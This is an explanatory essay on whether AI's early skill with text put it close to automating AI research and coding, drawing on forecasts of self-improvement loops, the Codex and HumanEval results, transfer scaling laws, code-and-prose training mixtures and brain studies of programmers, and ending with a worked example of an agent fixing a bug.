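# Language skill as the route to automated coding and AI research

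## The argument and the order of abilities it rests on

AI research and development is the work of making better AI systems. It includes research, which means deciding what to try, and engineering, which means building and running it. The people who do this work at the leading laboratories spend most of their time at a computer, working with papers, code, experiment logs and messages to colleagues. AI systems became good at handling text before they became good at most other things. One argument about the future of AI is that if AI research consists largely of text, and AI is good at text, then AI may have started out unusually close to being able to do the work of improving AI.

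The systems in question are language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict the next token of a text, often a word or a fragment of one. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model trains on very large amounts of text and code. Developers usually train it further after that. One method is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, in which the model attempts a task and receives a reward if it passes an automatic check, such as a set of tests for a program it wrote. An agent is a language model that has access to tools such as a command line and works in a loop of actions and results. Compute is the processing power used to train models, run them and carry out experiments.

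A self-improvement loop is a cycle in which AI systems do work that yields better AI systems, which then do more of that work. The idea is much older than language models. In 1965, the early computer scientist I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity could also outdo them at designing machines, and so could build a still better one. The order in which abilities arrive matters a great deal in the language argument, but not in Good's, because his machine has all of them at once.

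### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument is short:

1. People do frontier AI research on computers, and mostly in text.
2. AI became good at text before it became good at most other things.
3. A self-improvement loop needs AI systems to take over AI research. It does not need them to take over all human labour.
4. So language models arrived close to the tasks that the loop needs.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument most bluntly in 2024, in the *From AGI to Superintelligence* section of Situational Awareness. He wrote that the loop doesn't require robotics or laboratory work: "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research." He was answering people who doubt that AI will transform much soon because robotics is hard and biology research has to be done by hand in a laboratory. Researchers and engineers at leading AI laboratories can do their jobs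 "fully virtually", he wrote, and the research job is simple to describe: read the machine-learning literature, come up with questions or ideas, implement experiments to test them, interpret the results, and repeat. Extrapolating from existing trends, Aschenbrenner thought AI could match or surpass the best humans at this work by the end of 2027.

As evidence that the job is straightforward, he cites a few famous advances that look trivial when written down. One added a normalisation step, which rescales the numbers inside a network to keep them in a workable range. Another replaced f(x) with f(x) + x, so that each layer of a network adds a correction to its input instead of computing everything afresh. A third, by his account, was fixing an implementation bug in earlier work on how a model's performance grows with its size and its data. These cases show that an important result can fit in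 a few characters of code, but not that it was easy to find. Somebody had to pick f(x) + x out of a vast number of other changes of the same length, most of them useless, and trust the result enough to build on it.

Situational Awareness also contains a story that counts against this argument. An intern at a frontier laboratory told Aschenbrenner that they had spent the past few months mostly suggesting experiments, which a senior researcher said were unnecessary because the senior researcher could already predict the outcome. Both presumably had the same papers and code to read, but the senior researcher also had years of experience trying things out on models. The ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before their results are known is called research taste. Much of it is probably tacit knowledge, which practitioners use but have not written down, or cannot.

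Aschenbrenner expected AI to acquire this too, by taking in the whole literature and every experiment a laboratory has run, and perhaps through training to predict how experiments turn out. That may well work, but learning from a laboratory's record of successes and failures differs from skill with language, and anyone making the argument should keep the two separate. He also conceded that limited compute would slow the loop, and that the last tenth of a researcher's job might be especially hard to automate. If AI takes over 70 percent of some kind of work, he noted, the remaining 30 percent soon becomes the bottleneck. His best guess, for which he gave no derivation, was that this long tail would cause a delay of a couple of years.

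Ajeya Cotra had already published a more gradual version of the argument on the blog Planned Obsolescence, when GPT-4 was current. She objected to the usual two-phase picture, in which humans do all the research until a superintelligence appears and does all of it. GPT-4 could not take over AI research, but it could write code, suggest ideas for experiments and help to find bugs, which was enough for researchers to hand over small pieces of their work. If this makes the next model easier to build, and that model can take on harder pieces, then a feedback loop has already begun, though it is slow and still involves people. Her evidence was anecdotal: several researchers she knew said that delegating simple tasks made them more productive, and one of them put off coding during a six-hour ChatGPT outage. This is good evidence that researchers had made a habit of using the model, but rather weak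 evidence that it sped up their work. Her version still usefully loosens the third premise, because it lets AI research pass to machines one task at a time, and the open question is then the order of the tasks.

One reason to expect software near the front of that order, and the rest of research further back, is that a program is both text, which suits a language model, and easy to test, which suits any system that learns by trial and correction. Research in general is also written down, but it is harder to test. Some of the most valuable work may also happen before the writing, when a researcher looks at a confusing situation until a pattern appears. Finding out whether the pattern was real can take months.

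By 2026 the emphasis had moved towards software. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay, asks readers to grant four things before it turns to policy:

- AI research and engineering consist substantially of finding optimisations in complex software, designing and testing training experiments, and building interfaces.
- A great deal of this is "essentially reducible to the engineering of software".
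- Models are reaching high levels of human competence.
- Laboratory leaders are serious about automating research in the near term, and their staff are truthful when they report that AI already writes a large fraction of their code.

Aschenbrenner's researcher began by reading the literature, but this job description leaves out reading papers and begins with slow code. The newsletter asks readers to assume these points and does not argue for them at length. The last point is a judgement about people's honesty, so it adds little independent support, but it does show that the argument now depends mainly on the word "reducible". Speeding up a piece of software reduces almost entirely to engineering, because anyone can time it before and after. An experiment also ends up as code, but someone has to choose which experiment to run before writing that code.

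The premise about order also needs a qualification, because AI became good at some games before it became good at text. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo, a system for playing Go, passed the best human players before any language model could hold a conversation. The language-first order is the narrower observation that AI became fluent in text before it became competent at physical work or at long independent projects. This is enough for the argument, since games were never going to lead to AI research by themselves and AI research does not require robots.

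### Three ways to read "close"

The conclusion has language models arriving "close" to the tasks of AI research, and people who accept it can mean quite different things.

They may mean that language skill is sufficient. Research would then be reading and writing of a very high standard, and a model that kept improving at text would end up doing it, with little else needed. If so, the faults in AI-run research should look like faults of comprehension or expression, and should shrink as models get better at predicting text. One difficulty is that pretraining rewards a model for continuing a text as its human author did. It doesn't reward proposing a better experiment than people would have thought to write down, and it gives the model little information about matters that people rarely write about.

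A more modest claim is that language skill gives a model a starting point for further training. Reinforcement learning makes this plausible, because a model that is rewarded only when a check passes learns nothing from the reward until an attempt succeeds. If a share p of its attempts pass, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, or fifty for a model that passes one time in fifty. A program that emitted random characters would have a p so small that, for any serious test, it would in practice never earn the reward. Pretraining on human text and code raises p enough for the model to start learning from the reward. On this view, language skill let AI begin on research tasks, and its further progress depends on what it can practise.

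It is also possible that language mattered little beside automatic checking. Code comes with tests, the tests provided the reward, and text just happened to be the form that code takes. AlphaGo is the obvious case for this view. After initially learning from the best human games, as Situational Awareness recounts, it started playing against itself and soon became superhuman. There was no language in it anywhere, and the rules of Go settled who had won. If checks are what count, progress should turn up wherever a check exists, whether or not the work is text, and should lag in written work that has none. (AlphaGo is an awkward witness, since it too had a human starting point. The games of strong players did for it roughly what human writing does for a language model.)

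These views conflict only if one of them has to explain all of AI research. Language skill might be nearly enough for summarising a paper, and checking results might account for most of the progress on making code run faster.

### The order that earlier writers expected

That language would come early was not obvious, and some of the people who thought hardest about machine intelligence pictured it otherwise.

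In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report, Alan Turing considered where to begin in building a thinking machine. One way was to replace every part of a man with machinery, including cameras and wheels, and let the result roam the countryside to find things out for itself. He thought this was probably the sure way but much too slow. He proposed instead a "brain" more or less without a body, with at most organs of sight, speech and hearing, and listed five fields it might work in: games, the learning of languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. Games and cryptography suited it best because they required little contact with the outside world, while translation and mathematics suited it less well. Learning languages would be the most impressive, being "the most human of these activities", but it seemed "to depend rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible".

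Turing hedged his doubt with "seems", and he put translation among the more promising fields. Like Aschenbrenner 76 years later, he was looking for work that a machine can do without touching the world. He wrongly placed language learning outside this category because he was thinking of how a child learns, by moving about among the things that words refer to. Pretraining is closer to his favourite field, cryptography, where the analyst must work out the system behind a heap of intercepted messages. He compared the cryptographer's problem to the physicist's, with the messages as evidence and the system as the laws of nature, and remarked that a discrete machine could handle the cryptographer's material far more easily.

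Turing had also foreseen the automation of programming by a different route. In a lecture the year before, he divided the people around a computer into servants, who feed it cards and fix what breaks, and masters, who plan its instructions. He said that mechanical limbs and sense organs would replace the servants, and that the masters were at risk too, because once any technique becomes stereotyped, someone can write instructions that let the computer carry it out alone. He expected the masters to resist by wrapping their work in mystery and "well chosen gibberish". He had in mind programmers turning their own routines into programs, one technique at a time, and did not mention a machine that learns to program from what programmers have written.

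Half a century later, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described what he called a seed AI, a system designed from the start to understand and rewrite itself. In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed giving it a codic cortex, which would do for code what the visual cortex does for sight. A person who looks at a program for tic-tac-toe reads it line by line, works out what each line should do, and reasons up to the purpose of the whole. Unless the program is very small, the reader loses track of the connections on the way. A codic cortex would take in all the code at once, up to the limits of working memory, and a missing safety check would stand out immediately. He suggested that it could be built by running each line on perhaps a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, and letting the results form a picture of what the line does. "A codic cortex doesn't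 write code. It sees code," he wrote, and writing would come later, after the system had formed concepts about what it saw.

Language models learned to code without such an organ. They process a program as a string of tokens, like any other text. They do share some features with what Yudkowsky proposed. A model takes in a whole file at once, if the file fits within its text limit, and an agent that runs its code on test inputs gathers some of the evidence he wanted the organ to gather. He also expected an immature seed AI to start on small parts of itself, using clear measures of performance supplied by its programmers. This is similar to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but he did not propose training the AI on human writing first.

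In 2014, Nick Bostrom put reading late in the sequence. In his account, an AI first reaches roughly human ability and then quickly gains a great deal from what people have already written. *Superintelligence 6*, a page from an online reading group on his book, summarizes the idea by saying that a smart AI might read the whole internet quickly. Bostrom's example was a system that reads with a ten-year-old's comprehension but fast enough to get through hundreds of millions of web pages. It thinks faster than an adult but knows much less. A few weeks later it has mastered the Library of Congress and, by his reckoning, has become at least weakly superintelligent.

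Three writers are not a survey, and others may have guessed better. But each of them had reasons, and the reasons were not silly.

### What changes when reading comes first

Bostrom's scenario can be stated as a formula, which makes it easier to see what the language-first order does to it. He wrote the speed of an AI's improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

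Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If all the effort comes from the AI itself, so that optimisation power equals its intelligence I, and recalcitrance is a constant k, then dI/dt = I/k. Intelligence then grows exponentially, as I = A·e^(t/k), where A is the starting level, and a smaller k means faster growth. A library of unread books keeps k small until the AI has read them all. In Bostrom's example the books run out only after the AI has reached human level, so easy gains are still coming when the AI can use them to improve itself.

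He made this low recalcitrance conditional on the AI reaching human level without earlier access to the material, or without having been able to digest it. Language models don't meet that condition. They took in a large part of what people have written at the very beginning, when they were far below human level at most things and could do nothing to improve themselves. People already obtained the gain from this material over several years of pretraining ever larger models, so it can't be obtained again. A reader's reply in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* had made much the same objection, that the reserves of hardware and content both looked likely to have been used up already and were one-off events in any case, and it was right about content.

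The objection also applies to one of the advantages Aschenbrenner listed for automated researchers in Situational Awareness, that they will be able to read every machine-learning paper ever written. When he wrote that, models had already read a great many of these papers but were not yet doing the research. Reading the published literature therefore can't be the main advantage an automated researcher has over those models. The objection doesn't affect other items on his list, such as learning from every experiment in a laboratory's private records or thinking about each of them at length.

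The models also had not exhausted the text they had read. A model that has processed a paper once in training is far from mastering it, and a later model may learn more from the same page. Laboratories also produce new logs and code every day, but this material arrives only as fast as people and machines produce it, whereas Bostrom's scenario needed a large stock that had already accumulated.

The early development of reading skill also explains why the abilities of current models are uneven. Human researchers learn to read papers and to run experiments over the same years, so their knowledge rarely gets far ahead of their competence. Language models could use the vocabulary of machine learning and describe its standard methods and famous results well before they could carry out a week-long project. Researchers measure the ability to complete long tasks by time horizon, which is the length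 of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. A system with wide knowledge and a short time horizon is useful for small tasks in many parts of the work at once. This makes Cotra's gradual handover plausible and gives little support to the idea of a sudden leap, though a leap could still come from elsewhere, such as better algorithms.

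### Three questions for each stage of a project

How close language models' early abilities were to those needed for AI research depends on the kind of work, and a research project involves several kinds. Suppose a researcher suspects that a different normalisation step would let a model learn more from the same compute. She has to find out who has tried it, decide whether it deserves a place in the queue of experiments, write the change and fit it into a large existing codebase. Then she runs the comparison and works out whether the difference is real. If it is, her colleagues may train the next model with it.

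We can ask three questions about each stage. The first is whether the work is text, meaning a person could do it by reading and writing alone. The second is whether the work is easy to check, meaning a procedure can check it automatically, with few resources compared with the work itself, and seldom passes a bad result. The third is what failure looks like, because an obvious error does much less harm than one that looks like success. The answers below are starting expectations.

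| Stage | Is it text? | Is there a cheap check? | What does failure look like? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a piece of code | Yes | Often: run the tests | A crash or a failed test, and sometimes code that passes and is wrong |
| Engineering in a large system | Mostly, though it helps to know how the system behaves in use | Partly: tests cover what somebody thought to test | A fault that surfaces weeks later in another component |
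| Reading the literature | Yes | Rarely | A fluent summary with a false claim in it, or a missing paper |
| Choosing what to try | The proposal is; the grounds for it may not be | No: the experiment is the check | Weeks of work and compute on a question that was not worth asking |
| Running experiments and interpreting them | Commands, logs and numbers, mostly | For crashes, yes; for conclusions, seldom | A bug that looks like a discovery |
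| Training the next model | The training data and the code are; the product is a model | No: training and measuring it is slow and expensive | A model that scores well and does worse in use |

Writing code has a yes, or nearly a yes, in both of the middle columns. It is therefore a natural place for a language model to start, but success there reveals little about why the model succeeds, since all three readings of "close" predict it. Reading the literature is a better test because it involves text but has hardly any checks. Tuning a program for speed is also a better test, because the measured running time provides a reward whether or not the system can explain in words what it did.

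## How models trained on text learned to write code

The public web contains a lot of code, usually accompanied by English. Programmers write comments beside their code, projects publish manuals with example commands, and people on question-and-answer forums describe problems and get replies with code that solves them. Python programmers also write docstrings, which are short descriptions placed directly under a function's name, just before the code that does what they describe. A model that learns to predict the next token in such a file learns, among other things, to produce code that fits a description, without having to be told that writing programs on request is a task.

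The order of text in the training data affects what a model can easily generate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, presented Codex, an OpenAI model whose descendants powered the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Codex could write code from a docstring, because code usually follows the docstring on GitHub, but it was hard to get Codex to write a docstring from code. The researchers therefore trained a separate version on problems with the docstring moved to the end. Its docstrings resembled those people write, including some like "I just found this function online".

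### How predictable code is

Software researchers had measured the predictability of code well before large language models existed. The usual measure is cross-entropy, which is low when a model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. For a text of n tokens a₁ … aₙ it is

H = −(1/n) × Σ log₂ p(aᵢ | a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token, given the tokens before it. The unit is bits. A model that gives the right token a probability of 1/4 every time has a cross-entropy of 2 bits, and one that gives it 1/256 every time has 8 bits.

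*On the Naturalness of Software* (Hindle, Barr and colleagues, 2012) measured the predictability of English and Java with n-gram models, which predict each token by counting. Apart from some smoothing for rare sequences, the probability of a fourth token after three given ones is the number of times the four-token sequence occurred divided by the number of times the first three occurred. The researchers trained each model on 90 percent of a collection, tested it on the other 10 percent, and averaged the results over ten such splits. For English prose from two standard collections, the uncertainty was about 10 bits per word when the model used only word frequencies and just under 8 bits when it used longer sequences. For ten Java projects it was far lower, under 2 bits per token in some cases, even with the comments removed. These figures are roughly equivalent to choosing among a couple of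 hundred equally likely options for each English word and as few as four for each Java token.

Hindle and colleagues tested whether their models had learned only Java's grammar, since Java is a much simpler language than English and its grammar requires certain tokens. They trained a model on each of ten projects and tested it on the other nine. All ten projects follow the same grammar, yet the models always did worse on other projects than on code from their own. Each project evidently has its own habits in naming things and calling functions. Grammar therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it could be a large part of it. Later researchers excluded syntax tokens and found that code was still more predictable than English, but only slightly.

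Hindle and colleagues built a completion tool that improved on the one in the Eclipse editor, and they imagined a model so good that "most of the programming work can be done by just hitting a tab key". But a model that predicts code well may still fail to write correct code. If a model has a cross-entropy of 2 bits per token on a 100-token function, its chance of reproducing that exact function is 2^(−200), which is effectively zero. A huge number of other functions would do the same job, but many more look just as plausible and don't work, and somebody has to run them to tell which ones do.

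### Codex and the HumanEval test

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could write simple Python programs from docstrings, although OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to generate code. Chen and colleagues called this ability rudimentary but exciting. They wrote a test called HumanEval to measure it, and GPT-3 solved none of the 164 problems. Each problem gives the model a function's name, inputs and docstring. Unit tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, then check what the finished function returns. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to problems from many other sources.

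Chen and colleagues made Codex by further training GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 159 gigabytes of Python from public GitHub repositories. The largest model solved 28.8 percent of the problems with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts at each, it solved 70.2 percent according to the paper's abstract and 72.3 percent according to its results table. They also tested two models from outside OpenAI, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, whose developers had trained them on a general text collection that was 8 percent code.

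| Model | Parameters | Code in training | Solved, 1 sample | Solved, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT models of comparable size to GPT-Neo | A few billion | No deliberate share | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 8% of the data | 6.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 8% of the data | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex, small | 300 million | Further training on Python | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex, large | 12 billion | Further training on Python | 28.8% | 72.3% |

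The GPT-J row is the most informative. GPT-J has half as many parameters as the 12-billion-parameter GPT that solved no problems, and it differed mainly in its training data, about one-twelfth of which was code. The GPT models were fluent in English, but fluency barely helped on this test until a model had also seen a fair amount of code. A small Codex model matched GPT-J with a twentieth of the parameters.

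The scores for several attempts use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples passes all the tests. Generating exactly k samples and looking would leave a lot to luck. The researchers instead generated a larger number n, counted the c samples that passed, and calculated the chance that a random choice of k of them would include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

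Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen samples fail. Suppose a model writes 20 samples for a problem and 4 of them pass. A single sample then passes with probability 0.20. For five samples, C(16, 5) is 4,368 and C(20, 5) is 15,504, so pass@5 is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.20)^5 gives 0.67, but Chen and colleagues showed that it is biased. They used n = 200 and averaged pass@k over all the problems.

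The large Codex's success rate averaged 28.8 percent but varied widely between problems. After 100 attempts at each problem, nearly three in ten remained unsolved, so its chance on those must have been tiny. With a 28.8 percent chance on every problem, it would have solved practically all of them. In three examples from Chen and colleagues, it succeeded 90 percent of the time at adding one to each number in a list, 17 percent at summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.5 percent at undoing a simple cipher that rotates letters in groups of three, even though the prompt included the code that applies the cipher. Even a 0.5 percent success rate would produce some correct programs that later training against automatic tests could reward.

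A version of Codex trained further on correct standalone functions solved 37.7 percent of the problems with a single sample. When the researchers generated 100 samples per problem and kept the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, the figure rose to 44.5 percent. When they kept a sample that passed the tests, it rose to 77.5 percent. The model's probabilities reflect what code normally looks like, and selecting by them helped a little, but far less than selecting by tests. This favours the view that easy checking accounted for much of the score, although the tests could only select from programs the model had written, and those included a correct one for more than three-quarters of the problems.

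Docstrings generated from code can't be checked by running tests, so Chen and colleagues graded 1,640 of them by hand. They accepted 20.3 percent, compared with 32.2 percent for code under the same sampling settings. This is not a clean comparison of English with Python, because they had no strong expectation about which should be easier and many docstrings on GitHub are carelessly written. The results do show that a model can write fluent English about a function and still describe it incorrectly. Common faults were leaving out an important detail and guessing from the function's name, which led the model to invent an unrelated problem.

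Codex also had weaknesses to be expected from training on other people's text. If the code in the prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, even when the prompt asked for correct code, and the gap grew with model size. Buggy code on GitHub tends to be followed by more buggy code, and a better predictor reproduces that pattern more faithfully. Other failures are harder to explain as imitation. Chen and colleagues built synthetic docstrings by chaining simple instructions, such as making a string lowercase or removing every third character. Each extra instruction cut the pass rate by a factor of about two or three, whereas a person who can chain two such steps can normally chain ten. Chen and colleagues also wrote that a strong student who had just finished an introductory course should beat the largest Codex, despite having seen far less code than the hundreds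 of millions of lines in its training data.

Scores for a single attempt rose quickly over the next two years. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists 47.0 percent for a later OpenAI code model and 69.5 percent for an openly available model with 34 billion parameters. The first Codex had needed 100 attempts to score about as high as the openly available model.

### How much the English was worth

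Codex models that started from GPT-3 learned faster than models trained from scratch on only the Python files, but they finished no better. This surprised Chen and colleagues, who had expected GPT-3's good command of English to help because HumanEval states its problems in English. They suggested that the Python dataset was so large that the head start no longer mattered.

The model trained from scratch must still have learned a good deal of English, because it could read the problems. Its 159 gigabytes of training data were full of docstrings, comments and English function names. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears against the idea that language skill brought AI to programming. The experiment shows that separate training on prose was unnecessary when so much annotated code was available, but not what would happen with unannotated code.

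*Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the developers of Code Llama, Meta's family of code models, later found that for a given budget it was better to start from their general model, Llama 2, than to train the same architecture on code alone. This and the earlier finding can both be true, because a model that learns faster will be ahead whenever training stops early. If the budget excludes the training of Llama 2 itself, the comparison overstates the advantage of starting from a language model.

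Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, put a number on the head start. They trained some models from nothing on Python and others first on English text and then on Python, and compared the loss, which is cross-entropy on Python files that the models had not seen. For each pretrained model they worked out how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from nothing. While Python is scarce, that amount follows a simple law:

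D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

- D_T is the effective data transferred, meaning the extra Python that the English pretraining was worth, in characters.
- D_F is the Python that the pretrained model actually trained on, also in characters.
- N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode vocabulary and position.
- k, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments. For English to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

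For a model with 40 million parameters that is given 300,000 characters of Python (a few thousand lines), (300,000)^0.18 is about 9.7 and (40,000,000)^0.38 is about 774, so D_T is 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or roughly 142 million characters. The English was therefore worth about 475 times as much Python as the model had been given. In Hernandez and colleagues' own graph, the figure for the same case is about 1,000 times, so the law is accurate to within perhaps a factor of two here.

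Because α is small, D_T grows much more slowly than the amount of Python. With ten times as much Python, 3 million characters, D_T rises only to about 215 million, so it falls from 475 times the amount of Python to 72 times. For the large Codex model, with 12 billion parameters and about 159 billion characters of Python, the law gives a D_T of about 13 billion characters, which adds 8 percent to the data Codex already had. This extrapolation is weak evidence, since both the model and the dataset are larger than any in the experiments, but it agrees with what Chen and colleagues saw.

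Hernandez and colleagues found that their smallest models, with about a million parameters, did worse on large Python datasets if they had first trained on English. Training on ten or a hundred times the data they should have needed did not remove the disadvantage. The researchers called this effect ossification and thought larger models might behave differently.

The researchers were also concerned that stray Python in their English text might explain the apparent transfer. Before any Python training, their larger models performed as if the text had contained about 0.3 percent Python, so the researchers added that much. If stray code had explained the whole effect, this should have doubled the effective amount of Python. It rose by a factor of 4.5 instead, and they concluded that most of the effect was real transfer from English. However, they measured loss on whole Python files, which contain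 English comments, so a model that predicted the comments better would have a lower loss even if it predicted the code no better. None of the models had to write a program that ran.

Code in other programming languages was better preparation than English alone. When half of the pretraining data was code in languages other than Python, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. In the example above, D_T becomes about 546 million characters, nearly four times as much. Hernandez and colleagues had expected a bigger difference and called the gain modest. A more recent experiment is consistent with this result. *Scaling Laws for Code: Every Programming Language Matters* (2025) compared training twice on 64 billion tokens of one programming language with training once on those tokens and once on 64 billion tokens of another. For most languages with little code available, adding a second language helped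 more than repeating the first.

The evidence for the law is narrow. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) points out that Hernandez and colleagues studied transfer in one direction, from English to Python, and did not vary how much English text the models were trained on.

### Mixing text and code

Developers now usually train models on prose and code together, and recent experiments vary the proportions. A second paper called *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), subtitled *A More Data-Hungry Regime*, compared pure code with mixtures containing 30 and 70 percent natural language. Both mixtures reached a lower loss than pure code below about 40 training tokens per parameter. The 70 percent mixture was best only below 5 tokens per parameter, which is too little training to be practical, and quickly fell behind above that.

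Hernandez and colleagues also found that prose helps when code is scarce. The Codex result fits this pattern less well. Codex had 12 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, about eight tokens per parameter, so by this standard it should have gained something from English. Mixing prose into the data differs from starting with a finished language model, so the two results don't flatly contradict each other, but their disagreement is a reason not to treat the Codex finding as settled.

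Developers of coding models include a small share of prose in the training data. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) describes Mify-Coder, whose developers began with code alone, added prose and then mathematics, and settled on 78 percent code, 12 percent prose and 10 percent mathematics. DeepSeek-Coder, an earlier and larger family, used 13 percent natural language. Those developers also wanted the models to remain good at following English instructions, so the figures don't isolate the effect of prose on programming ability.

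Another approach is to leave out one source of training data at a time. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) did this for models with under a billion parameters and measured how well they predicted examples of code, mathematics and general knowledge. General web text helped with all three, and the paper calls it a kind of "glue" between them. Wikipedia contributed little to code or mathematics. A collection of code helped with mathematics more than a collection of mathematical web pages helped with code, the reverse of what many researchers had assumed.

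Most published ablations test whether code makes a model better at language, rather than the reverse, but they still bear on how much the two have in common. Aryabumi and colleagues examined this in 2024 with mixtures of a fixed total size. In such mixtures, adding code means removing prose, so a worse score on English could come from either change. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) therefore included a second set of mixtures, which kept the amount of prose constant and added code to it.

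*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) pooled results from many existing models and put the best share of code for reasoning in natural language at 15 to 25 percent, slightly refining an estimate of 25 percent from Aryabumi and colleagues. Such averages hide differences between tasks. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared models trained with 25, 35 and 45 percent code and found that more code went with better scores on some tests of scientific and social reasoning and worse scores on physical reasoning. Results differed even between tests of the same skill. On three tests of whether one passage follows from or answers another, models of a billion parameters trained with more code scored worse on two (correlations of −0.53 and −0.68) and slightly better on one (0.25). These correlations rest on only three proportions of code, and the paper warns that small models may be a poor guide to large ones.

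Prose and code have enough in common that training on a moderate amount of one can help a model with the other. The size of the benefit depends heavily on how much of the target material the model already has, and GitHub provided a great deal of Python.

### What people use when they program

Studies of people learning to program also bear on whether programming is a language skill. In *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages* (2020), Prat, Madhyastha and colleagues tested adults with no programming experience on reasoning, working memory, numeracy and aptitude for learning foreign languages, then gave them ten 45-minute lessons in Python. Across three measures of success in 36 learners, reasoning and working memory explained an average of 34 percent of the differences between learners, language aptitude 17 percent and numeracy 2 percent.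 For learning speed alone, the study attributed 43.1 percent of the differences to language aptitude.

The 43 percent for language aptitude favours the language view most, but it needs care because it comes from stepwise regression, which credits any overlap between predictors to whichever enters first. Taken singly, reasoning had a correlation of 0.66 with learning speed, language aptitude 0.56 and numeracy 0.52. Language aptitude and numeracy were therefore much closer than in the regression, where numeracy explained only 6 percent of the variance. For the quality of the program that learners wrote at the end, reasoning explained 50.1 percent of the variance and language aptitude added 8.7 percent. An aptitude for languages seems to help people get through the lessons, while reasoning matters more for what they can do afterwards.

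Brain scans suggest that people who already program understand code mainly by using brain regions outside the language system. Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020) asked programmers in a scanner to predict the output of short programs (*Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*). Other trials posed the same problems in English, so the researchers could separate reading code from solving the problem. They first located each person's language system and multiple demand system, a network that is active in many kinds of difficult thinking, including logic, mathematics and holding things in memory.

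Code strongly activated the multiple demand system, both in 24 people reading Python and in 19 reading ScratchJr, a children's language that uses pictures instead of words. The language system responded much less to code than to sentences. It responded more to Python than to meaningless strings of letters, but this was not true of ScratchJr. English words in the code apparently did not cause the response to Python, because replacing the English variable names with Japanese ones did not change it, even in people who knew no Japanese. Ivanova and colleagues concluded that people can understand code without engaging the language system, though they allowed that it might help while someone is learning. The programs were only a few lines long, and participants did not have to write or debug code.

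Liu, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, reached a similar result with 15 expert programmers. The brain areas that responded more to real code than to scrambled code overlapped most with those for formal logic. They overlapped little with those for language, but people who processed language more on the left side of the brain also processed code more on the left, and the degree of leftward bias in one accounted for about 66 percent of the variation in the other. Liu and coauthor Marina Bedny later scanned undergraduates before and after a first course in Python. They found that students reuse areas for logic that are in place before the course begins, according to OneNeuro's *Researchers watched students' brains as they learned to program* (2025).

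Writing code may not be much like writing prose. *Reading and Calculation Neural Systems and Their Weighted Adaptive Use*, a review of brain-scanning studies, reports that Krueger and colleagues found quite dissimilar brain activity in the two tasks, and that writing code drew on regions used for spatial ability and planning.

Some evidence, however, suggests that people process code and language in similar ways. In *Computer programmers show distinct, expertise-dependent brain responses to violations*, Kuo and Prat (2024) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 45 programmers as lines of Python appeared piece by piece. Items that made no sense in context and items that broke the grammar each produced the response that the same kind of error produces in a sentence. The response to broken grammar was stronger in better programmers. Kuo and Prat note that similar responses occur with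 music and mathematics, and that their method can't show whether code and language use the same parts of the brain.

A language model has no language system in this anatomical sense. To predict a program's next token well, it has to learn some of the abilities that programmers use to write code, and much of what people use seems to be reasoning and working memory. The chained docstrings showed that Codex was weak in these areas. Each instruction was as easy to read as "convert the string to lowercase", but the pass rate fell by half or more with each additional instruction the program had to carry out.

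## From writing functions to software engineering

Codex had to write each function without running its code, reading the error and trying again, so its mistakes stayed in. Most programmers would do badly under that rule too. HumanEval also left out much of what software engineers do. An engineer often starts with a vague complaint about a program with thousands of files, and has to find the fault before fixing it.

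### One session on a bug report

Suppose a shop uses an open-source program for its monthly sales reports, and somebody complains that it crashes for new customers. A developer hands the complaint to an agent. The language model in the agent can only produce text, so a surrounding program, the scaffold, runs the commands that the model writes and adds their output to the text that the model reads next. The session might go like this:

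1. The complaint mentions the average order, so the model writes a command that searches every file for "average". Eleven matching lines come back.
2. The model opens the likeliest file and reads a function that adds up a customer's orders and divides by the number of orders.
3. It writes a three-line script that requests a report for a customer with no orders, and runs it. The program crashes. The error message names the file, the line and the cause, which is division by zero.
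4. The model edits the function to return 0 when there are no orders.
5. It runs the project's 340 tests, and one that used to pass now fails. The code that draws charts had relied on the division error to leave new customers out, and it now plots them at zero.
6. The model makes the function return an empty value instead, changes the chart code to skip empty values, and adds a test for customers without orders. All the tests pass, and the model writes a summary for the developer to review.

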